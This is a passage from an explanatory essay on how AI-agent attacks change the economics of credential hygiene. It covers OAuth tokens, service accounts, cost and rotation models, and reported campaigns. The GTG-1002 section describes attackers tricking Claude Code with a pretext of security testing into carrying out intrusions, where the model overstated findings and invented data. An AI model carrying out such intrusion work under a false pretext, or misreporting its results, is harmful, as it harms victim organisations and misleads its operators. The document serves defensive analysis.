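# How faster attacker iteration changes the economics of credential hygiene

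## Credentials, OAuth grants and service accounts

Credential hygiene means tracking every credential and permission in an organisation, limiting what each one can reach, and removing those that nobody needs any more. A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove its identity or its right to access a system, such as a password, cryptographic key, certificate or token. Security teams have to fit credential hygiene around all their other work.

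An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. Attackers can use one to do much of the repetitive work of an intrusion. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), for example, describes attackers whose agents searched public code for the secrets of business applications and then acted inside the affected organisations. If trying a credential now takes less work, forgotten credentials may deserve more of defenders' time than they get, depending partly on what they are and why they still work.

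### One company connects a calendar

Larkfield, an invented company, has 150 employees and uses Microsoft 365 for email and calendars. Its office manager, Joan, signs up for an online tool that lets clients book meetings. The tool has to read her calendar, add events to it and send confirmations from her address.

Before OAuth, Joan would have had to give the tool her email password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most such connections today, lists the problems with this. The tool had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. Joan could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other tool too, and a break-in at any one of them exposed everything the password protected. OAuth instead gives the tool a token, which the standard defines as "a string denoting a specific scope, lifetime,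 and other access attributes".

The tool sends Joan's browser to Microsoft's sign-in page, where she enters her password and second factor, so the tool never receives either. If Microsoft finds no earlier record of consent, it shows a consent screen with the publisher's details and the permissions, called scopes, that the tool requests. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* lists the three scopes that matter here: Calendars.Read, Calendars.ReadWrite and Mail.Send. Joan accepts, and Microsoft records an OAuth grant, the standing permission for this tool to reach this data. Her browser carries a code back to the tool, which exchanges it for two tokens.

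The app sends the access token with every request for data, and the token soon expires, usually after an hour at Google. The app sends the refresh token only to the sign-in service, which returns a new access token. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default (24 hours for single-page apps, which run inside the browser), and Microsoft issues a new one at each use. A booking tool that uses its refresh token regularly can therefore keep its access for years without Joan seeing the consent screen again. Microsoft does not revoke the old refresh token when it issues the new one, so the app must delete the old copy securely.

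What an application can access under an OAuth grant depends on the grant's type as well as its scope. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which let an application act for a signed-in user, from application permissions, which let it act on its own. For example, an application with Files.Read.All as a delegated permission can read only the files that the signed-in user can open. If it has the same scope as an application permission, which generally only an administrator can approve, it can read every file in the company's tenant (its separate area within the shared cloud service).

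### What a password reset leaves working

Suppose Joan suspects a break-in and changes her password. Whether the booking tool loses access depends on how the password is changed, which few office managers would guess. According to Microsoft's table of revocations, if the tool runs on a vendor's server, its refresh token still works after the user changes the password, after a self-service reset, and after an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal. The token stops working if the administrator resets the password in the admin center for Microsoft 365 or for Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

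Whether a Google OAuth token survives a password change depends on the data it covers. Under the policy in Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing the password revokes both access and refresh tokens for applications that read a user's mail, except those built on Google's Apps Script. Tokens that cover only a calendar remain valid, according to *Why do Google accounts with calendar scopes aren't turning invalid when changing their password?*, a support note from Nylas, a company that sells calendar and email connections.

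Multi-factor login doesn't help, because it checks a person who is signing in, and a tool with a refresh token doesn't need to sign in as Joan again. Attackers exploit this by building an application and tricking someone into consenting to it. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* warns that password resets and multi-factor requirements are not effective against such an application. But in Microsoft's own table, two kinds of administrator reset do cancel the token. The discrepancy is probably partly due to the difference between a token and a grant. Cancelling the token stops the tool only until Joan next signs in to it. The grant stays on record, so Microsoft can then issue the tool new tokens without showing a new consent screen.

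Microsoft has closed part of the gap. The security blog Insinuator (2026) describes continuous access evaluation, generally available since January 2022. When someone disables an account, changes a password or turns on multi-factor login, Entra alerts the servers holding the data, which can then refuse an access token that has not yet expired. But going by the revocation table, Joan's booking tool would still have a valid refresh token after she changed her password, and could presumably use it to get another access token.

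### Accounts that belong to software

Many connections don't involve a user like Joan. Larkfield runs a small program that copies invoices every night from cloud storage into its accounting system. The program uses a service account, which is an account for software rather than for a person. At Google, such an account belongs to the application and needs no user's consent. The program signs a request with a private key and gets an access token in return. The key is a secret, a term that also covers the passwords and certificates that software uses to prove its identity.

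In Microsoft's terminology, a service principal is the identity an application holds inside a customer's tenant. The booking tool's vendor registers its application once, in the vendor's own tenant. When Joan consents, a service principal for the tool is created in Larkfield's tenant. According to Microsoft, it determines what the tool may do there and which resources it can reach. An application with one registration and a separate service principal for each customer is called multi-tenant.

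The arrangement is convenient but concentrates risk. The vendor holds the application's secret, and Larkfield cannot replace it. Someone who steals that secret can try to access every customer's tenant. The secret may be all the thief needs if a customer has approved application permissions. If the customer has approved only delegated permissions, the thief also needs users' refresh tokens, which the vendor stores too.

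According to Microsoft's *Securing workload identities*, software identities are harder to manage than people's accounts because they cannot perform multi-factor login, often have no formal lifecycle, and have to store their secrets somewhere. Microsoft sells rules that block a service principal when it shows signs of compromise. As of 2024, those rules covered only single-tenant applications that a company had registered in its own tenant, so they would not have covered the booking tool.

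### How access outlives its purpose

Eighteen months later, Larkfield switches to a different booking tool. Nobody cancels the old grant, because nothing breaks if it stays. The grant is now stale, meaning it is still valid but no longer useful to anyone at Larkfield. The developer who wrote the invoice program also leaves. The program keeps running, but its service account is now orphaned, meaning nobody knows who is responsible for it.

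Being orphaned and being stale are independent conditions. The orphaned account is in use every night, which is why nobody will want to touch it. The stale grant clearly belongs to Joan, who has forgotten it.

*The Layoff Aftershock No One Talks About* (2025), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, says that employees leave while their keys, tokens and service accounts stay. This is only partly true of tokens. Once administrators have revoked a leaver's access, Microsoft issues that user no new tokens for any application tied to Entra, and existing access ends as the old tokens expire. The leaver's own delegated grants are then useless, but this does not remove service accounts they set up, keys they pasted into scripts, or permissions an administrator approved for the whole company. Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* describes how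 teams also forget applications built for a single task once the task is done, and cites a breach at the internet company Cloudflare in which attackers got in through identities that should already have been removed.

### The hygiene tasks

People use "cleaning up credentials" for at least six different jobs, and doing one of them often leaves the others undone.

- Inventory means finding out what exists. Microsoft's Entra admin center shows the applications a user has approved, but for one user at a time, so Larkfield would have to look 150 times. A script that exports every grant to one file is faster. For organisations with many applications and users, Microsoft recommends a weekly review.
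- Ownership means that someone answers for each account. Microsoft accepts a user or a group, and wants the account's purpose, review period and expected lifetime on file as well. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, has published advice that insists on a named human, because a team alias is not enough.
- Narrowing permissions keeps the connection and shrinks what it can reach. If an account can read and write every file, Microsoft suggests checking whether reading would do. The same idea applies to time: standing access stays in force around the clock, and the ISACA article would have administrators borrow their privileges for a task and hand them back.
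- Rotation replaces a secret with a new one and disables the old one. It is the right response to a leaked key, but it leaves the account and its permissions as they were. Nor does it reach accounts that an intruder has added: Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports attackers creating administrator accounts in a way that bypasses password rotation.
- Revocation cancels a token, a grant or a secret so that it stops working. Joan's password reset shows why it matters which of the three somebody has cancelled.
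- Deletion removes the account or service principal itself. Microsoft's sequence is to tell the owner, disable the account and only then delete it, so that if some forgotten nightly job fails, the change is still easy to undo. A vendor cannot do this on a customer's behalf by deleting its own registration, since that removes the service principal in the vendor's tenant only.

### What "faster" means

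Attacker iteration is the loop of trying something, reading the result and trying again that makes up much of an attacker's work. AI could speed it up by cutting the time per attempt, cutting the cost per attempt, or letting attackers run more attempts in parallel.

Some invented numbers show why it helps to separate time per attempt, the number of attempts in parallel and cost per attempt. Suppose a skilled person needs 30 minutes, at $20 of labour, to test one leaked key and see what it opens, and an agent does the same in five minutes for 50 cents. Two hundred agents running in parallel make 2,400 attempts an hour, compared with the person's two, at a total cost of $1,200 an hour. Time per attempt matters most when a defender has noticed something and is hurrying to revoke access. The number of agents in parallel determines how many leaked keys an attacker can test before their owners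 rotate them. Cost probably matters most for Larkfield, whose forgotten grant may have been safe for years only because testing it was not worth half an hour of anyone's time.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the group that gains initial access to an organisation's systems sometimes hands that access to a second group in less than 30 seconds. Mandiant attributes this speed to the two groups now working together directly, whereas the first used to sell the access on underground markets. The figure reflects a change in how criminals organise themselves. It does not measure the cost of an attempt, and Mandiant does not attribute it to AI.

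### The claim and its rivals

One argument for shifting effort to credential hygiene is that AI agents let attackers try more targets, more often, for less money. Credentials that nobody uses or owns suit that kind of attack because they stay valid for a long time, no second factor protects them, and nobody is likely to notice odd behaviour. On this view, organisations should move effort away from exotic AI threats and towards removing unused grants and finding owners for service accounts. The argument also depends on these credentials being, or becoming, a common way in, and on their removal costing less than the harm it prevents.

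Versions of this argument are now common in the industry. The ISACA article argues that attackers have become faster at "the boring parts", such as testing passwords and tokens. It advises companies to start with one important business process and then remove stale accounts. *IT and security leaders of the AI era must go back to basics* (Bernardes Teixeira, 2026) argues that excitement about AI distracts from basic identity controls. Both are opinion pieces, and the ISACA one offers no data. *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) reports similar advice from Microsoft, which sells identity products.

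A competing view is that faster attackers make patching more urgent than credential hygiene. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and customers are exposed until they install the fix. If agents shorten the time from clue to working attack, a patching schedule that used to be adequate no longer is. When a flaw lets an intruder in without logging in, the company's credentials are irrelevant to that first step. On this view, time spent tracing the owner of a service account would be better spent patching.

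The other rival view holds that AI has produced new kinds of attack and that the money should go toward stopping them. Kutscher (2026), in *New Mandiant AI security report*, writes that by the end of 2025 attackers were building language models into malware so that it could generate code on demand, and that defenders must move away from static controls. Mandiant names two such programs, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, which query a language model to evade detection. It also describes "distillation attacks", which extract a company's proprietary intellectual property. Yet Kutscher attributes most successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures. One example, a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT, is hard to assign to either view. It ran prompts through an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to look for GitHub and NPM tokens, the everyday credentials of software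 developers.

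## A cost model for an unused credential

### When an attempt pays

An attacker who works for money will generally try a credential only if the expected gain is greater than the cost. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the value of a success to the attacker, and c the cost of the attempt. On average, an attempt pays when

p × V > c

Suppose a thief has a token for Larkfield's forgotten booking grant, with a 1% chance of finding something to sell for $5,000. (All figures for Larkfield are invented, as are the delays and discovery rates in the formulas that follow.) The attempt is worth $50 on average before costs. If it costs $100, mostly in skilled labour, the thief loses $50 on average. If an agent does the work for $2, the thief gains $48. To be profitable, a success would have to bring in more than $10,000 when an attempt costs $100, but only more than $200 when it costs $2.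 These costs cover everything from finding the token to reading through what it opens, so they are higher than the cost of testing a single key.

The break-even value has fallen by a factor of 50, although Larkfield has changed nothing. How many more companies become worth attacking depends on how credential values are distributed. Suppose the number of credentials worth at least a given amount doubles each time that amount is halved. A pool with 100 credentials worth at least $10,000 would then have 5,000 worth at least $200.

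Long before AI agents, security economists used similar reasoning to explain why so many careless people come to no harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) observes that close to two billion people used the internet, many without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost barely depends on the number of users attacked, from targeted attacks, which require some effort for each user. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people. To compensate, a targeted attacker has to find victims of well above average value, who are rare. Herley reports, for example, that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. He concludes that most users never experience most attacks.

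An agent doesn't fit neatly on either side of that distinction. It still spends effort on each target, reading files and deciding what to try next, but that might cost only $2. Herley's targeted attacker also needs to see a victim's value in advance, because investigating the wrong victim wastes expensive time. If investigating is cheap, the attacker can just try a credential to find out what it gives access to.

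*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that someone attacking a whole population faces a "sum-of-effort" defence, in which profit depends on everyone's precautions taken together. This challenges the common idea that security is only as good as its weakest link. The paper's example is a bank customer who uses their dog's name as a password. Knowing customers' dogs' names would open an occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many insecure practices are similarly hard to turn into a profitable attack, even when plenty of profitable targets exist.

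If it costs $5 to find each dog's name, a million names cost $5 million. At five cents each, they cost $50,000, and the attack may well be profitable. The argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* still holds, but each practice that was safe because attacks were expensive needs to be rechecked at the lower cost.

This model is limited because both papers use incentives to explain harm that ordinary internet users did not suffer, and a company's service accounts may be much more valuable than a consumer's email. The model also covers only attackers who want a profit, and a government that wants one company's mail can afford to lose money on every attempt. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* accepts weakest-link thinking for high-assurance settings but rejects it for financially motivated crime.

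### Costs that agents may not cut

An attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) calls the failures false positives, meaning targets attacked for no gain. He shows that as viable victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably reach drops sharply. In Larkfield's case, a 1% success rate means 99 failures for each success. If the rate were 0.1%, at $2 per attempt, a success would have to be worth more than $2,000 for the attacker to profit.

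The success rate could fall as attempts take less effort, because attackers will try credentials they would once have thrown away, and several groups may be working through the same leak. But an agent that reads the context around leaked keys and skips the useless ones would raise the rate. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

Turning access into money also takes work. Suppose every successful break-in needs another $1,000 of human labour, perhaps to sort the stolen mail and negotiate with the victim. The break-even value then falls from $11,000 with $100 attempts to $1,200 with $2 attempts, a ninefold drop instead of a fiftyfold one. It can't go below $1,000 until someone automates some of that labour too.

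Each hygiene task acts on a different part of the inequality. Deleting an account or cancelling a grant reduces p to zero for that credential. Narrowing permissions reduces V. If the booking tool could only read free and busy times, a thief might get $100 from it, which is too little to justify an attack even at $2 an attempt. Rotation doesn't change V, but it limits how long a thief can use the credential.

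### Rotation and the delay before use

Larkfield rotates the key for its invoice program every T days. Suppose the key leaks at a random moment between two rotations, and a thief tries to use it after a random delay averaging m days. What is the chance that the thief tries it before the next rotation?

If u days remain until the next rotation, the chance that nobody has used the key by then is e^(−u/m). This assumes that the chance of use is the same on every day after the leak. The leak is equally likely at any point in the interval, so u is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. Averaging over those values and subtracting from one gives the chance of use before rotation:

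1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

With rotation every 90 days and an average delay of 90 days, the chance of a first use is 37%. If the average delay falls to one day, the chance rises to 99%, so the schedule hardly protects the key from a first use. The result depends only on the ratio of the rotation interval T to the average delay m, so Larkfield would have to rotate daily to get back to 37%.

| Rotation interval | Average delay 90 days | Average delay 7 days | Average delay 1 day |
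|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 37% | 92% | 99% |
| 30 days | 15% | 77% | 97% |
| 7 days | 4% | 37% | 86% |
| 1 day | 0.6% | 7% | 37% |

Rotating credentials monthly instead of quarterly helps a lot against a thief who is slow to use a stolen one, but does almost nothing against a thief who needs a day. Real delays vary with where a secret leaks, and a key in a public code repository is likely to attract attention sooner than one in a private chat.

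The formula overstates the benefit of rotation when the new key doesn't stay secret, as it assumes. If the old key leaked through a script that copies it into a public file, the script will publish the replacement too. The formula also counts only the first use, which understates the benefit, because rotation ends continuing access unless the intruder has created another way in. Under a 90-day schedule, a key leaked at a random time stays valid for another 45 days on average. That limit matters to a thief who wants to read each month's invoices, but not to one who copies everything in the first hour.

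Larkfield could also rotate the key when it learns of a leak. If it detects the leak and replaces the key within an hour, and attackers take a day on average to use a leaked key, the chance of use is about 4%. Scheduled daily rotation leaves a much higher chance of use and takes far more work. Faster attackers therefore make detecting leaks more valuable, and can make scheduled rotation less valuable.

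### What happened to password expiry

Organisations have long required employees to change their passwords every few months, which is a form of scheduled rotation. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) describe *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* as the first large-scale study of whether this works. They quote a defence of the practice that includes its main limit, which is that expiry helps only against an attacker who intends to keep coming back, not one who will do all the damage right away.

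They then tested whether it locks out even an attacker who comes back. They had the password histories of more than 7,700 defunct accounts at their university. They wrote a program that applied common small changes to an old password, such as raising a digit by one or moving a symbol from the end to the beginning. The program learned from some accounts which changes to try first, and the researchers measured its success on others.

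An attacker with unlimited guesses would have found the next password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on a 2010 processor. An attacker guessing at a live login page would have found 17%, with fewer than five guesses on average. People who had changed a password in a guessable way before were likely to do so again, and for them the unlimited attack succeeded 63% of the time. Zhang and his co-authors suggested that it might be appropriate to abandon password expiry, perhaps in exchange for asking users to choose much stronger passwords.

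The study covers one institution, and the researchers had no comparable group of users whose passwords never expired, so they could measure how well expiry shuts out someone who already has a password, but not whether it leads people to choose weaker ones. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues, 2018) examined that second question with two online surveys about workplace passwords. People under expiry rules did not report habits that would make their passwords much weaker, though the replacements they described seemed no stronger than the originals. Self-reports like these are weaker evidence than a set of real passwords.

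*Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies* (Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2015) mathematically analyzes the case where an attacker doesn't have the old password and is guessing, and finds the benefit of expiry relatively minor at best. A simple calculation shows why this might be so. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password once in a year, and the user's password is random. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it within the year. If it changes every quarter, the attacker covers a quarter of the possibilities each time, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (3/4)^4, or 68%. Even constant changes would reduce the chance only to 63%, whereas a slightly longer password would reduce it far more.

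Guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bind federal agencies and influence many companies. Under the current authentication volume (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), services must not require users to change passwords periodically, but must force a change if there is evidence of compromise. The previous edition only advised against periodic changes.

Applying this rule to the invoice program's key would be a mistake. The authentication volume defines a password as a secret that a person is meant to choose and memorise or record. The main volume, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), states that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to programming interfaces on a person's behalf, which includes service accounts and much of what OAuth does. The evidence also applies less well to keys. A program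 can generate a random new key unrelated to the old one, so the pattern-guessing that Zhang and his co-authors studied would fail. The timing problem still applies, because even a random replacement does not help if a thief has already used the old key.

### How long a stale grant can wait

Joan's stale grant needs a different calculation, since Larkfield can simply remove it. Suppose attackers find and misuse grants like this one at a steady rate of r per year. If Larkfield removes the grant D years after it goes stale, the chance of misuse before removal is

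1 − e^(−rD)

If the grant stayed in place, an attacker would reach it about once in ten years at a rate of 0.1 and about once every six months at a rate of 2.

| Time until removal | r = 0.1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| One year | 9.5% | 86% |
| Five years | 39% | over 99.9% |

Compared with leaving the grant in place for five years, removing it after a week cuts the chance of misuse by 39 percentage points at the low rate and 96 at the high rate. Removing it after a year cuts the chance by 30 points at the low rate but only 14 at the high rate, because by then most of the misuse has already happened. If misuse would cost Larkfield $50,000, going from the low rate to the high rate raises the value of removal after a week from about $19,600 to $48,100 and lowers the value of removal after a year from about $14,900 to $6,800.

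A yearly review does somewhat better than this, because few grants go stale on the day after a review. If grants go stale at random times through the year, the average gain from yearly reviews rises from 35 points at a rate of 0.1 to about 70 at 0.5, then falls to 43 at 2. Above roughly 2.7, the gain is smaller than it was against slow attackers. A company that responds to faster attackers by adding staff to its annual clean-up may therefore get little for the money. It might gain more by cancelling grants as part of dropping a vendor or offboarding an employee.

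The formula assumes the same risk every year, no matter how long a grant has already survived without misuse. If the rate rises from 0.1 to 2 tomorrow, a grant that has been unused for five years has an 86% chance of misuse in the next year, the same as one that went stale yesterday. Some old grants have probably survived because they are hard to find or open nothing of interest, so the rate for those is lower. A company with a backlog usually can't tell which ones they are without checking each grant.

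For many credentials, faster attackers won't change the decision. If it costs Larkfield $200 to find and remove a grant, and prompt removal is worth $19,600 even against slow attackers, the company should have removed it years ago. Speed changes the decision for grants that previously weren't worth removing. Suppose the rate for one such grant was 0.0005 a year, because almost nobody would try it at $100 an attempt. The expected loss over five years was about $125, less than the $200 removal cost, so leaving it alone was sensible. If cheaper attempts push the rate to 0.05, the expected loss rises to about $11,000. The attacker's break-even value matters to the defender mainly because a change in it can increase the expected loss this much.

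### How much to spend

None of this tells Larkfield how large its security budget should be. The standard starting point is a model from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company has a set of information with a chance v of a breach, and a breach would cost L, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z on security reduces the chance from v to S(z, v). The company wants the largest net benefit:

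(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

It should keep spending until another dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose Larkfield has a 20% chance of a breach that would cost $200,000, so its expected loss is $40,000. Spending $10,000 would halve the chance to 10%, and another $10,000 would reduce it to 6.7%. (These figures follow v/(1 + z/10,000), where v is the initial chance and z is the dollars spent, a simple member of one of the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied.) The first $10,000 cuts the expected loss by $20,000, and the second cuts it by only about $6,700. The best budget is $10,000. If faster attackers raise the initial chance to 40%, the best budget rises to about $18,300. If the initial chance were 5%, the best budget would be zero.

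For both of their families of curves, Gordon and Loeb found that the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For Larkfield that ceiling would be $14,700. The figure has become a popular rule of thumb, and it depends on several assumptions:

- A company that spends nothing keeps the risk it had, and one with no risk to begin with stays that way.
- More spending always reduces the chance of a breach, but each dollar achieves less than the one before.
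- Enough spending can bring the chance as close to zero as the company likes, though never all the way.
- The company knows v and L, and counts only its own losses.

Deletion violates the third assumption, because at a finite cost Larkfield can delete the invoice account so that nobody can ever use it again. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) allows for threats that a company can remove completely by spending enough. With curves that fall to zero and stay there, the best budget can approach half of the expected loss. Willemson also shows that a curve that never quite reaches zero can give the same result, so the 37% ceiling fails even under the original conditions. If one technical requirement about the curve's smoothness is relaxed, the best budget can come close to the whole expected loss.

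Willemson also points out that the model counts only the drop in vulnerability, although security spending can also make an attack more expensive for the attacker. This is a serious gap when studying faster attackers, because the model has no variable for the attacker's cost. Anyone who wants to model the effect of cheap agents has to guess how they change v and enter the result by hand.

The fourth assumption is a particular problem for OAuth, because if someone stole tokens from the vendor of Joan's booking tool, the vendor's other customers would be harmed too. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model by its inventors and a colleague, describes an extension that includes losses to outsiders. A vendor that considers only its own losses will tend to spend too little on protecting those tokens, and Larkfield can do little about that except remove its own grants.

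The best budget doesn't always rise with vulnerability, which may be a more useful result for Larkfield. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, a certain amount of spending squares the chance of a breach. It cuts a 50% chance to 25%, but a 90% chance only to 81%. Because the same spending reduces the risk much less when a breach is nearly certain, a control can become a worse investment as the threat grows. This happened with the yearly review.

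### Comparing hygiene with patching and detection

*Investing in Cybersecurity* recommends funding the investments with the largest benefits first and working down. Larkfield has to apply that advice to the next $1,000 it could spend on each control. Suppose it had divided its budget well before agents arrived, so that another $1,000 spent on any control would have prevented $1,500 of expected losses. Here are two ways faster attackers might change this, again with invented figures.

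| Next $1,000 spent on | Before | After, if agents mostly speed up exploits | After, if agents mostly speed up credential testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unused credentials | $1,500 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Patching sooner | $1,500 | $4,500 | $2,000 |
| Detecting intruders | $1,500 | $2,500 | $2,200 |

The return on removing credentials doubles from $1,500 to $3,000 in both cases, but Larkfield should move money towards hygiene only if agents mostly speed up credential testing. If they mostly speed up exploits, meaning attacks on software flaws, the next $1,000 should still go to patching. Evidence that attackers now test leaked keys in minutes would explain the higher return on removing credentials, but Larkfield would still need to know how the other two rows had changed.

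If the budget was already badly divided, the reason to change it may have little to do with AI. Perhaps removing the first 50 stale grants would always have prevented $6,000 of losses per $1,000 spent, but no one at Larkfield had the job. In that case, the company should move money to hygiene whether or not attackers get faster. The return would fall as the easy grants ran out and only the accounts that take days to trace remained, so the right amount to move might be small. Agents can also lower the cost of the defender's work, for example by tracing owners or testing patches, which could change the order of priorities again.

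The next dollar should therefore go to hygiene if it would now prevent more loss there than in patching or detection. Faster attacker iteration is the reason to change priorities only if it has also raised the return on hygiene by more than the return on the alternatives.

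## Three campaigns run with AI agents, 2025 to mid-2026

The Larkfield figures are based on the assumption that an agent cuts the cost of an attempt from $100 to $2. Attackers don't publish what they spend, so the nearest thing to evidence is what companies have seen while investigating attacks. Three companies that sell AI services have each described a campaign in which attackers relied heavily on AI. Each company has a commercial interest in AI looking important, and each could see only part of the attack it described.

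### GTG-1002 and its 30 targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation being run through its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four, or about 13% of the targets.

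The group had built software that split an intrusion into small jobs and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences. Each job looked routine on its own, and Claude did it without context about the larger purpose. Once an operator had named a target, the agents surveyed its systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data. They worked mostly with open-source tools that professional testers also use.

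Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the choice of which data to take. In a shorter web version of the report, Anthropic counts perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Two worked examples in the full report compare the time Claude and the operator spent. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours emptying a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. An operator who spends ten minutes on every four hours of agent work could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once, but the real number was probably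 much lower because somebody also had to check whether the agents' results were true.

Credentials mattered mainly once the group was inside. In the first worked example, the agents got in through a software flaw, so deleting stale accounts would not have kept them out. Claude then took certificates from configuration files and tried them on databases, internal APIs and logging systems to learn which credentials worked where. This is lateral movement, the use of access to one system to reach others. In the database example, Claude logged in with a stolen credential, identified the most privileged accounts and created a back-door account that rotating credentials would not have removed.

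Credential hygiene could have limited this second stage by restricting each certificate to fewer databases and by not leaving certificates in files. But Anthropic does not report whether any of the credentials were stale or orphaned, and ones in daily use would have worked just as well for the group.

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything. Checking a password takes only a login attempt, but judging whether a document is really secret takes a reader who knows the subject, so errors about documents offset some of the labour that the agents had saved.

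Human approval also slowed the operation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. A useful credential found at six on a Friday evening would presumably not have been approved for use until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later.

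Anthropic ended the campaign after the sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems. Over ten days, it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Anthropic does not explain why most of the 30 targets resisted the attacks. A supplier can intervene this way only if the attacker uses a model it monitors, and Anthropic could see only the use of Claude.

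### What outsiders doubted

Several experts questioned how much of this anyone outside Anthropic could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search their own systems for the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others, but everyone else still has to rely on the company's account. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the theft of credentials from files and the use of valid accounts, but it draws on Anthropic's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

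Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. This is the most important doubt for the cost model. Automated scanning was cheap long before language models, so an agent saves the attacker very little by running a scanner and saves money mainly by doing work that people used to do.

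Anthropic's partial answer includes Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. The company also cites the request rate, which it corrected a day after publication from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is faster than a person can type, but a simple script could easily match it. The better evidence is that Claude took in large amounts of stolen data and produced comparatively little text. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude was analysing the data itself rather than writing explanations for an operator, and an ordinary scanner cannot read a company's files and rank them by their value to a spy.

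The 80 to 90% figure also depends on what one counts. It covers tactical operations, most of which came after people had built the framework, which Klein described as the hardest part of the whole system. If a team spent months on the framework (Anthropic doesn't say how long it took), the agents' share of the entire project would be much smaller. CyberScoop also found at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work.

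Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about how much this matters. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was plausible but probably overstated, and that the invented findings and the low number of breaches were believable. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the attacks trivial but was worried because the AI had largely directed the sequence.

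Even the attacker's motive is in dispute. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could run their own, and suggested they wanted to be seen. Klein based the attribution on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and other evidence he would not disclose. If Saade is right, GTG-1002 is a poor guide to how an attacker who wants money or secrecy would use agents.

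### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

The next attacker is a greater threat to Larkfield because they had no particular victims in mind. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's threat intelligence team, describes how they got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. A FortiGate sits between an organisation's network and the internet, and often lets employees connect from home. Amazon believes the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, probably motivated by money.

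The attacker's software searched the internet for FortiGate management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them. This worked where the owner had exposed the page to the internet, chosen a weak password and not required a second factor. The Hacker News (2026) and Amazon both stress that the attacker exploited no flaw in the FortiGate devices. Probably fewer than 600 organisations were affected, because Amazon found clusters of devices that seemed to belong to one large network or to a company managing IT for others. Amazon does not estimate how many devices the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown.

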